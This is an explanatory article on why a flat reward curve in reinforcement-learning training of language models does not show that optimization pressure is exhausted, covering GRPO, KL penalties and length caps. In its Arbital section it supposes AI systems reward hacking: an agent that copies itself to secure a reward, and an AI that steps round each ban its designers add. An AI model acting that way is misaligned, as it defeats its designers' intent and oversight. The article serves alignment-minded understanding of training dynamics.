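# Flat training reward and exhausted optimization pressure in reinforcement learning

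## What a flat reward curve measures

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers track training by plotting the average reward at each step. The curve often rises and then stays flat for a long stretch, which is called a reward plateau.

A flat reward curve shows only that the average score has stopped changing. The system may still be changing, and the reward may still be causing those changes. People commonly take a plateau to mean that training has nothing left to do. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models with modest hardware, gives the clearest statement of this view. It says that a run that climbs and then levels off near a sensible accuracy has succeeded, that its signal is used up,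 and that further training mostly wastes budget. This is often good advice about spending, but the curve alone can't show that the signal is used up.

### How a reward changes a policy

The system being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over actions in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is usually a whole response, so the policy is the model itself. A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from an automatic check such as a unit test or a comparison with a known final answer. Training on automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and its reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

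Training should raise the expected reward, the average over everything the policy might do. Nobody can differentiate a unit test, so the update has to work around the scoring rule. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard way, the policy gradient. For a response y to a prompt x, the weights θ change in proportion to

A · ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient on the right is the direction in weight space that makes this response more probable. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect. Subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy. It does not bias the estimate, because probabilities must sum to one, so adding the same bonus to every response favors none of them.

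Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. For rollout i with reward rᵢ,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) note in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* that the model learns nothing from such a group.

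Under this formula, the height of the reward curve doesn't determine the size of the update. The curve plots the group means, averaged over prompts, and GRPO first subtracts each group's mean from its rewards. If half the prompts in a batch always succeed and half always fail, the average reward is 0.5, but every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The average is also 0.5 in a batch where every prompt succeeds half the time, yet there the rewards within each group are as spread out as pass-or-fail rewards can be.

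### The other terms in the update

The reward is rarely the only thing that changes the weights. A typical loss also includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model from before this stage of training. The drift is measured by KL divergence, which is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. A coefficient β sets the penalty's weight, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy gets high scores in ways the designers did not intend. Some recent training recipes leave the penalty out, and RLVR code often turns it off.

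An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out, which can encourage exploration. Clipping, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, only removes the incentive for large changes to the policy. Once a good response has become more than, say, 1.2 times as likely as it was at sampling time, the reward term stops favoring further increases on that batch. The policy can still move beyond that limit. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that clipping limits the incentive but does not bound the probability ratio itself. With only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio starts at one, so clipping has no effect.

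Weight decay is easy to forget because the optimizer applies it outside the loss. In AdamW, a widely used optimizer, each step subtracts a small fixed fraction of every weight, separately from the gradient (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), so weight decay acts even when the gradient is zero. GRPO runs do use weight decay. For example, *CoRPO* (2025) lists 0.1 as the default for its own training.

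Put together, and leaving aside how the optimizer rescales the gradient, one step looks roughly like this:

total update = reward term − KL term + entropy term − weight decay + sampling noise

The push from the reward term alone is the reward pressure, whether or not something else on the line cancels it.

### Why it matters whether the push has ended

This bookkeeping matters because of two arguments about advanced AI. Both come from Arbital, a wiki where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others described problems in aligning AI with human aims.

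Arbital's *Edge instantiation* begins with the observation that, on many problems, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the space of solutions. Strongly maximizing a score that seems to favor some outcome may therefore produce a version of that outcome that nobody would recognize. For example, Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile, learned from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the true maximum would be a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces, because the score counts faces and more of them fit if they are small. The goal doesn't specify size, so maximization pushes it to an extreme. More generally, Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The problem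 goes beyond vague instructions, which might yield a random odd result, because maximization systematically favors odd results.

The page's second example is closer to a modern training run. An agent asked to fill a cauldron floods the building because every bucket raises its score. The obvious fix is to give a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. The agent can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that refill the cauldron if something goes wrong, and an expected-score maximizer will do so. A pass-or-fail reward in RLVR has the same shape as this revised score. It limits the reward for one attempt, but not the measures a policy might take to get that reward reliably. On a plot with an axis from 0 to 1, the resulting rise in average reward from 0.999 to 0.9999 is invisible.

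Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that if a search settles on a bad solution and the designers penalize it, the next-best solution is likely to be a close neighbor that narrowly avoids the penalty. In the page's example, an AI that aims at human happiness plans to administer heroin. When the programmers forbid heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they forbid a list of drugs, it starts researching a new one. When they forbid it to administer any drugs, it considers paying humans to do so. The argument has three conditions: some process is searching by a criterion that the neighbor also meets, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they value. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition because one can check every square, and chess doesn't meet the third because its rules define a win exactly.

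Neither argument is a finding about any particular system, and both have critics. In the comments under the second page, Paul Christiano doubts that sensible people would build anything of the form "maximize this, minus a list of penalties", since the design looks doomed from the start. Yudkowsky thinks the disagreement is about whether advanced systems will, at some point in their workings, take a maximum of anything over a rich space. Both arguments concern where the maximum lies, but in reinforcement learning a policy gradient takes small steps based on what the policy samples. It cannot reward an action that never occurs, so a run can settle far from any extreme solution simply because the policy never sampled one.

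Because of that gap, readers who take the arguments seriously want to know whether optimization has stopped, and in what sense. If the reward no longer exerts pressure on the policy and no higher-reward behavior is within reach, the behavior on the plateau is as extreme as this reward will make it, though it may already be bad enough. If the pressure continues, behavior that is acceptable now may change with further training.

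### Four meanings of "it has stopped"

The phrase can stand for any of these claims:

(a) The average reward is flat. Over some stretch of training the curve has no clear trend.

(b) The average total update is zero. Its terms cancel once noise is averaged out, so the weights don't drift in any direction.

(c) The reward pressure is zero. The reward term, taken alone, contributes no push.

(d) There is no headroom. No policy within reach of training would score higher.

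For headroom, a policy is "within reach" if a given run could find it from its starting point with its budget. The best such policy may be worse than both the best policy the network can represent and the best conceivable policy.

People slide from the first claim to the last without noticing, and none of the steps between them holds.

A policy's weights can keep changing while its average reward stays flat. This happens if the policy improves on algebra problems exactly as fast as it gets worse at geometry. The curve is also flat, at 1.0, when every rollout passes. All advantages are then zero, but weight decay still shrinks every weight. With the learning rate of one millionth that *DeepSeekMath* used and a decay of 0.1, the weights shrink by only one part in ten million per step.

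A KL penalty can exactly cancel the reward's pressure on the policy, so the update can be zero while that pressure remains. The policy then stays fixed until someone weakens the penalty.

Zero reward pressure does not imply that headroom is gone. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, all advantages are zero, and a policy that solved it would collect the full reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version. For any single prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most

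6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output and γ measures how sensitively the network's outputs respond to its weights. The average reward does not appear in the bound. When all likely responses score about the same, the gradient nearly vanishes, whether that common score is excellent or dismal.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can lead a policy into this trap even if the policy was not poor to begin with. In its single-prompt example, the starting model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. The basic policy gradient then raises the expected reward at every step of the first phase while driving the probability of the optimal response to almost zero. In this simple setting, the push on each response scales with its current probability times its advantage,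 so a common, fairly good response can outgrow a less common, better one. Once the better response is very rare, the signal that would favor it is very weak, and the policy stays on a long plateau well below the best available reward. The number of steps needed to escape grows exponentially as the tolerated shortfall from the optimum shrinks. Neither a KL penalty toward the starting model nor exact, noise-free gradients prevent this. The theorem covers a problem built for the purpose, so it establishes that such plateaus can exist but not how common they are. The result is still a concern for anyone worried about edges, because the better response that nearly disappeared could as easily be an exploit as an honest solution.

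Verma distinguishes saturated runs from collapsed ones by whether rewards vary within each group. They still vary in a saturated run, although the average is near its ceiling, whereas in a collapsed run every response in a group gets the same reward. Under the GRPO formula, a group with varied rewards has nonzero advantages. The saturated run therefore still has reward pressure, however faint (the size of the gradient near the ceiling is a separate question), even though the book describes its signal as spent. The collapsed run has no reward pressure, though it may have plenty of room to improve.

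A policy can keep changing even when its reward has no room to rise, because many policies can share the top score. If the reward checks only the final answer, a policy that solves every problem in three lines scores the same as one that takes three pages. Sampling noise can move the policy back and forth among such equals, and weight decay or an entropy bonus can move it steadily in one direction. This movement differs from edge instantiation, where the smiley faces shrink because smaller faces raise the score. Here, the length of a solution can change without affecting the score.

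### Which observations bear on which claim

The reward log is evidence only about whether the average reward is flat. Scoring a fixed set of prompts makes that evidence more reliable, because a changing mix of tasks can flatten or tilt the curve by itself.

To assess the total update, engineers can compare checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training, and look for change that continues in the same direction over many steps. Training software often also logs the KL divergence from the reference model, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes. A steady KL divergence is weak evidence that the policy has stopped changing, because a policy can change a lot while its divergence from the reference model stays constant.

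The spread of rewards within each group gives some indication of reward pressure. TRL logs the average spread, and *Training Metrics*, from the documentation of the verl-omni training library, defines the share of groups with zero spread. It attributes a persistently high share, for example above one half, to saturated rewards or badly chosen task difficulty, so this metric cannot distinguish solved problems from ones that are too hard. Computing the gradient of the reward term alone measures reward pressure more directly.

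Logged quantities are not enough to determine whether a run could still reach a higher reward. That requires searching for a higher-scoring policy, using methods such as more samples per prompt, longer runs, fresh starts, looser constraints, and people who look for exploits. Finding even one such policy that the run could have reached refutes the claim that no improvement remains. A failed search supports the claim only to the extent that the search was thorough.

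## How much gradient remains when almost every attempt succeeds

As long as a few attempts fail, the reward still produces a gradient for the policy. A model with a single weight shows how fast that gradient shrinks, and why the reward curve looks flat long before the gradient is gone.

### A policy with one weight

Suppose a policy faces one prompt with a pass-or-fail reward, and a single weight θ sets the success rate p through the sigmoid function:

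p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the policy succeeds half the time. As θ grows, p gets closer to 1 but never reaches it. The expected reward is simply p, and its gradient is

dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

When the success rate p is close to 1, the gradient almost equals the failure rate, 1 − p, and shrinks with it. If θ follows the gradient continuously, it eventually grows like log t, where t is training time, and the failure rate shrinks like 1/t. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth therefore takes ten times as much training in total.

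The same rate holds for softmax policies, which assign a probability to each action on a list (the sigmoid is the two-action case). *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, with exact gradients, the shortfall from the best reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) states the matching lower bound, so the shortfall shrinks no faster than that rate. The constant in the upper bound depends on the smallest probability the policy ever gives the best action. If that probability becomes tiny, as in the trap that Huang and colleagues constructed, the guarantee has little practical value.

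GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For pass-or-fail rewards this is √(p(1 − p)), so the gradient becomes

p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p))

Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that when the group is so large that its mean and standard deviation are exact, GRPO follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the gradient of the success probability p. Both functions are highest at p = 1, but GRPO's gradient fades more slowly as p approaches 1, and the failure rate shrinks like 1/t² with training time t.

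The table gives the training time for each stage of progress, in units in which θ moves at a speed equal to its gradient.

| Success rate | Change in θ | Reward gained | Time, plain gradient | Time, large-group GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2.4 | 0.09 | 95 | 14 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 2.3 | 0.009 | 905 | 43 |
| 0.999 to 0.9999 | 2.3 | 0.0009 | 9,005 | 137 |

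The weight moves about the same distance in every row, but after the first row each gain in reward is a tenth of the one before. On an ordinary plot, the first row appears as a steep climb and the last two as a flat line. Noise makes the later gains even harder to see. At p = 0.999, the average of 1,024 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.001, which is slightly more than the policy's entire gain in the last row. A plot of the failure rate on a logarithmic axis would show the progress much better, because the last three rows would each take up the same height.

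Neither gradient reaches zero at any success rate below 1. Arbital's cauldron example depends on the step from 99.9% to 99.99%, and a policy gradient does push toward that step, but only weakly. With the plain gradient, the step takes nearly 700 times as long as the climb from 50% to 90%.

### What a GRPO batch contains

Groups are small in practice, so when almost every attempt succeeds, most groups contain no failures and contribute nothing to the reward term. With p = 0.99 and groups of eight, all eight rollouts pass with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92.3%. The other 7.7% of groups are mixed, meaning that they contain both passes and failures. In a batch of 128 prompts, about ten therefore contribute to the reward term. At p = 0.9 about 73 contribute, and at p = 0.999 only about one does.

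Most of those mixed groups contain seven successes and one failure. Their mean reward is 0.875 and their standard deviation is 0.33, so each success gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. The failed rollout carries as much weight as the seven successful ones together. Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages then shrink to +0.125 and −0.875, the nearly threefold reduction that *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates for groups of eight.

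For the one-weight policy, the update from a group equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds its analysis on this identity. At p = 0.99, the standard deviation averages about 0.026 over groups of eight. The large-group formula would give 0.099, almost four times as much, because it does not account for most small groups containing no failures.

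The 1/t² law therefore holds only while a typical group still contains a failure. Once failures are rarer than that, the expected update is again proportional to the failure rate, and the 1/t law returns. For groups of eight, the update is then about 2.6 times as strong as the plain gradient, and the last row of the table takes about 3,400 units of time, compared with 137 for large groups. Without the division, the law does not change in this way. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that the expected gradient is then (G − 1)/G times the plain one for groups of size G, or seven eighths for groups of eight.

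In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the term advantage collapse for the lack of signal from groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. When they trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on math problems, collapse rates ranged from 28% to 45%, and the collapse wasn't visible in the loss or accuracy curves. Across 245 configurations, higher collapse rates early in training correlated with lower final accuracy (R² = 0.62). Since the configurations differ in model size and problem difficulty, part of that correlation may only reflect small models doing badly on hard problems.

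*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) trains agents to operate phone apps. Over the course of training, the advantages concentrated near zero, most strongly in groups where almost every attempt succeeded and the mean reward was close to 1.

Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If every prompt becomes easy at the same time, this partly offsets the shrinking gradient, and the weights keep moving faster than the raw gradient would suggest. But Razin and colleagues point out that Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so an easy prompt's contribution remains negligible when it shares a batch with harder ones.

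### What a flat average can conceal

These calculations assume that every prompt has the same success rate. If 98% of prompts always succeed and 2% succeed half the time, the average success rate is also 0.99, but only two or three of 128 groups are mixed instead of ten.

Training on one prompt also affects the others, because the policy uses the same weights for all of them. An update that comes entirely from the ten mixed groups changes the policy's behavior on the other 118 prompts and may make it worse. If failures appear among the attempts at a solved prompt, its advantages become nonzero again and the reward pushes its success rate back up. Reward can therefore plateau because gains on some prompts offset losses on others.

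Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, looked for this kind of turnover while training an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO. Validation accuracy leveled off after about 100 steps, but the number of previously solved problems that the model now got wrong kept rising. Late in training, the model got roughly 190 wrong out of about 500 that it had solved at some point.

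That count exaggerates the losses. It would rise even if the policy never changed, because every lucky success adds a problem to the "once solved" list and the next attempt may fail. The same flaw affects another of their figures. When they rechecked training prompts that the model had previously solved in every rollout, 269 of 1,275 checks (21%) found at least one failure. But a prompt with a constant 97% success rate would fail at least once in eight attempts 22% of the time.

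Their better evidence comes from two other measurements. In one, they started from a shared checkpoint and compared solved prompts that went straight back into training with the same prompts held out for 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The held-out prompts fell further behind as the delay grew, which sampling noise doesn't explain. In the other, they compared the model before and after training, with 64 attempts per problem. Among 292 problems that the original model solved less than half the time, GRPO raised 41% to a success rate above 80% and left 11% unsolved. An average over those problems would have shown a moderate improvement.

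Other work finds the same pattern. *RLoop* (2025) compares pairs of checkpoints and counts the validation problems that the later one has gained and lost. Early in training the gains outnumber the losses. Later the losses match and sometimes exceed the gains, although the model keeps solving new problems throughout. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks problems that a 7-billion-parameter math model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. A fair number became solvable, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solved, so the total fell despite the gains.

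### Getting signal out of solved prompts

As a policy improves, more of its training goes to prompts it can already solve. In the run by Chen and colleagues, the share of prompts with at least seven successes in eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3% over 20 passes through the data. Engineers can replace such prompts with harder ones, but hard problems with checkable answers are expensive to write. Several papers from 2026 therefore propose ways to make the solved prompts useful again.

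Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, observe that failures on such prompts exist but are rarely sampled. They sampled 128 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. On 2,147 questions, the model was right 121 to 127 times. For each of these, they took one wrong answer and cut it off at a point from which the model still recovered about half the time. They then trained the model with the question and this partial wrong answer as the prompt, so that roughly half the rollouts failed and the groups again contained both right and wrong answers.

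They compared this with ordinary training on several other sets of questions. The scores are averages over five math benchmarks.

| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6 |
| The 2,147 nearly solved questions | 40.7 |
| The full MATH training set | 40.9 |
| 2,147 new questions of medium difficulty | 44.0 |
| The 2,147 nearly solved questions with wrong beginnings | 44.5 |

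The second row is the crucial control because it uses the same questions without the wrong beginnings. It also shows that mixed groups alone don't guarantee progress. The runs used 16 rollouts per question, so at these success rates between 12% and 60% of groups should have been mixed at the start. The reward therefore provided a gradient, but benchmark scores hardly changed.

It is less clear that the training in the last row recovers signal left over from ordinary training, because continuing from a wrong beginning is a different task from answering a question, and the model learned something specific to it. When Kim and colleagues gave the trained model the first 30% of a wrong solution to other problems, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the starting model and 16.9 for the model trained on new medium-difficulty questions, which had similar benchmark scores. But the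 first 30% of a correct solution raised the trained model's accuracy by only 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the starting model. Adding the questions that the model had not yet mastered lowered the benchmark average to 42.3, which the paper does not fully explain.

This training also plateaued. Its best checkpoint came at step 600, and another 600 steps brought no improvement. Collecting new failures from that checkpoint and training on those instead raised the average from 44.5 to 45.0. The gain is small and comes from comparing the best checkpoints on the benchmarks themselves, so it is only weak evidence that the method can be repeated. All the results are for one small model on mathematics.

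Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, used a stricter filter, keeping about 4,300 MATH problems that the starting model solved in all eight attempts. Their remedy was to replace two rollouts with constructed failures whenever all eight rollouts for a problem succeeded during training. They produced these failures by telling the current policy to solve the problem like a student with a specific, plausible misconception and to end with a wrong answer. This gave the failures negative advantages and the six real successes positive ones.

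This approach averaged 31.5 over eight benchmarks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 28.9 for ordinary GRPO on the same problems. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 41.2 and 38.7. The smaller model's gain persisted across three random seeds, which gave 32.0 against 29.4 with a standard deviation of about half a point. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the gap was only 0.7 points.

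The controls show that the content of the failures matters. Swapping a wrong final answer into an otherwise correct solution lowered performance below that of ordinary GRPO on both models. The researchers also tried adding imaginary zero rewards when calculating the group's mean and spread. This gives every real success the same positive advantage, so it adds no information about which behavior is better. It helped the smaller model slightly, but on the larger one, every version did worse than ordinary GRPO, and three of five did worse than no training.

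This result seems to conflict with that of He and colleagues, who also add imaginary rewards to remedy advantage collapse and report gains of 4 to 6 points. However, their method also covers groups in which every rollout fails, and they trained on problems of medium difficulty. The benefit may come mainly from those failed groups, though their main comparison does not separate them from groups in which every rollout succeeds.

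Yang and colleagues also describe a run that tested the remaining prompts every ten steps and added any newly solved ones, 443 in all, to the pool that receives constructed failures. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a hard high-school math competition, rose from 22.08% to 32.71% in 80 steps. There was no matching run without the constructed failures, so their contribution to the rise is unknown. The main experiment is a reason to be cautious about crediting them, because ordinary GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's AIME 2025 accuracy from 13.1% to 27.4%, while training with constructed failures raised it to only 25.5%.

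It is surprising that ordinary GRPO gained anything here, since the problems had supposedly stopped providing a signal. One likely reason is that eight successes in a row are weak evidence that the model has mastered a problem. A problem with a 92% success rate passes the filter about half the time, then produces failures in later rollouts, and each failure gets a large negative advantage. Better answer formatting may also have contributed. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) notes that format correction accounts for most of the reported gains from training on a single example.

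### Saturated or stalled

Verma ran GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, until accuracy leveled off at 94–95%. The book classifies this run as saturated and recommends that the engineer stop training. If a run has collapsed or stalled instead, the book recommends changing the reward, for example by giving partial credit. It counts a run as stalled if most groups have zero spread in their rewards.

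Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model for which about 70% of training steps had zero reward and zero loss. The run looked so broken that someone had already drafted an order to stop it. But on the remaining steps, where groups were mixed, the average reward was 0.48, and the model was learning steadily.

But the rule fails when the success rate is close to 100%. With groups of eight and an average success rate of 94%, at least 61% of groups must be all-correct, however the successes are distributed over the prompts. At that group size, any run above about 92% counts as stalled under the "most groups" test. This would include the GSM8K run if it used groups of eight and its training accuracy matched the plateau. The book's dashboard avoids this problem by also logging all-correct and all-wrong groups separately. Many all-wrong groups mean that the policy isn't earning reward on the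 hard prompts, while many all-correct groups mean that it has mastered the easy ones.

The advice to stop also has good support. Kim and colleagues ran something close to a direct test of continuing with the same prompts, the same reward and ordinary sampling, and they found a gain of 0.1 points on nearly solved questions and 0.3 on the full training set. Yang and colleagues saw a larger gain from ordinary GRPO. That result is an exception, but it makes a short trial run a safer basis for deciding whether to stop than the shape of the reward curve.

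The plateau does not support the stronger claim that training has extracted what the model is capable of. Kim and colleagues gained nearly 4 points of benchmark accuracy from questions their model already answered correctly at least 94% of the time. To do so, they had to change what the policy saw during training, which in effect gave it a new problem with a new reward curve. Their result is evidence of room for improvement under a different training setup, but it does not show how much the model would have changed if the original run had continued.

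## Plateaus held in place by a constraint

A reward curve flattens near its ceiling because the reward puts little pressure on the policy there. It can also flatten far below the ceiling while that pressure is still strong, because another part of the training setup cancels the pressure or keeps it from changing the policy. The KL penalty is the clearest example, since a short calculation gives the exact point where the policy stops changing.

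### Where a KL penalty stops the policy

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference model. To find the best policy for a single prompt, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to one, and sets the derivative for each response y to zero:

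R(y) − β · (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for all responses, R(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) must also be the same for all of them. Any response with a higher reward has a penalty that is higher by exactly the same amount. No response then has an advantage over another, and the average update is zero. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently of earlier work in control theory.

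Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1% under the reference model, while all others have a reward of 0. At β = 0.2, the factor exp(1/β) is about 148. It raises the weight of the good response from 0.01 to 1.48, while the others keep their combined weight of 0.99. The good response's probability therefore settles at 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the probability would settle at 99.6%.

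At β = 0.2, the reward curve climbs to 0.60 and stays there. In the one-weight model of the previous section, the reward's gradient at that point is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. The penalty's gradient is −0.24, so the total is zero. Halving β shrinks the penalty's gradient to −0.12, so the next update moves the policy toward the rewarded response.

The policy stops at 60% because going further would increase the KL penalty more than the reward. A policy that always gave the good response would earn 0.40 more reward, but its KL divergence would rise from 2.09 to 4.61, which would increase the penalty by 0.50 at this β.

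Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the general case for pass-or-fail rewards. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of success by exp(1/β), so the height of the plateau depends on the reference model's success rate. At β = 0.2, prompts that the reference model solves 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the time level off at success rates of 13%, 60% and 94%. An average over such prompts may mostly reflect β and the starting model, even when it looks like a limit on the model's ability.

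Dymetman treats GRPO as maximizing exactly this objective, but that ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation. At a 60% success rate, the division roughly doubles the reward term and leaves the penalty unchanged, so GRPO would settle above 60% in this example.

Engineers often use much weaker penalties. *DeepSeekMath* uses β = 0.04, at which a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 72 billion, so the 1% response would end up at practically 100%. A KL penalty this weak does little to prevent an exploit that turns failure into full reward. As long as it stays in force, however, it strongly restrains the pursuit of small gains. In Arbital's cauldron example, a plan that works 99.99% of the time has an expected reward only 0.0009 higher than one that works 99.9% of the time, so at equilibrium the ratio of the better plan's probability to the other's is only about 2% higher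 than in the reference model.

These figures assume that the policy gains reward with the smallest possible increase in KL divergence. A policy that also changes its style throughout a long answer incurs a much larger penalty. If the change adds an average of 0.01 per token (a word or piece of a word), a 10,000-token answer adds 100 to the KL divergence. At β = 0.04 the penalty is 4, which is more than the whole reward. A coefficient that looks negligible can therefore hold back a policy that writes long answers.

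Lowering β can also make correct responses less varied. In the formula, all correct responses keep their original proportions to one another, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. Dymetman illustrates this limitation with sequences of three tokens that count as correct if the first and last match. The toy policy chooses the last token by looking only at the middle one. To be right every time, it must use each middle token with only one first token, so it can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. As β shrinks, the extra reward increasingly outweighs the loss of variety. Dymetman expects the same pressure to narrow the output of real language models, but this is a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

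### Resetting the reference model

Engineers can also loosen a KL penalty by replacing the reference model with the current policy. This resets the penalty to zero, so at first it doesn't oppose the reward. In the example, a reset at the 60% plateau lets training multiply the response's odds by 148 a second time, which raises its probability to 99.6%. Halving β from 0.2 without a reset gives the same result.

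If the reference is reset to the current policy after each stage of training, and each stage reaches its optimum, the policy after t stages is proportional to the original reference times exp(t · R/β). The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each stage but not in total. How well a KL penalty prevents reward hacking therefore depends partly on whether the training recipe resets the reference.

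Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for resets. In a case they constructed, a fairly good response crowds out a better one, and a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference does not prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, but a weak penalty has little effect until the better response is already extremely rare. Resets allow a strong penalty because each stage needs only a small improvement.

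They prove that if every stage ends close enough to its own optimum, the shortfall from the best reward after T stages is at most

β · log(2C) / T

where C is the number of samples the starting model needs, on average, to produce an optimal response. On most prompts, the probability of an optimal response also never falls below half its starting value. In the constructed problem, the number of gradient steps then grows roughly with the cube of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated shortfall, instead of exponentially. The guarantees on gradient steps cover only simplified policies that reweight fixed features.

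This result is about avoiding the trap, and a reset helps less once the policy is in it. Each stage multiplies the odds of the better response over its rival by a fixed factor, so the better response may need many stages to regain the probability it has lost. In practice, the policy must also sample that response.

Some large training runs do reset the reference. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing it every 400 steps, with β at 0.001, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model. Huang and colleagues also cite the ProRL project, which trained a small reasoning model for thousands of steps and reported that a penalty toward a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow the updates.

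### Limits on response length

Most runs cap the number of tokens in a response. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a response that hits the cap before stating its answer gets zero reward, even if its reasoning was sound. If longer reasoning makes a correct answer more likely but also hits the cap more often, the two effects cancel at some length, and the policy has no incentive to write more or less.

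With a length cap, both of the opposing pressures come from the reward, so the reward gradient is zero where they balance. An engineer can find out how much reward longer responses would get only by changing the cap. With a KL penalty, the engineer can measure the remaining pressure by computing the gradient of the reward term alone.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report such a change in *AceReason-Nemotron*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on math problems using GRPO, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus, and made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Under an initial cap of 8,000 tokens, accuracy fell as the model learned to compress its reasoning, then recovered over 1,000 to 2,000 steps. They then raised the cap to 16,000 tokens. Within 500 steps, the average response grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%,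 before both leveled off again.

The average of 4,000 tokens was only half the old cap, so an average well below the cap does not show that the cap has no effect. Hard problems need the longest responses, and the cap cuts those off. The share of responses that hit the cap is a better indicator. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* describes runs whose average response length settled at about 9,000 tokens under a 24K cap and about 5,000 under a 16K cap, but those averages alone don't show whether either cap still had an effect.

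The experiment is confounded because the number of rollouts per prompt rose from 8 to 16 at the same time as the cap changed. More rollouts give more mixed groups and a less noisy update, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy but is a less obvious explanation for the sudden growth in length.

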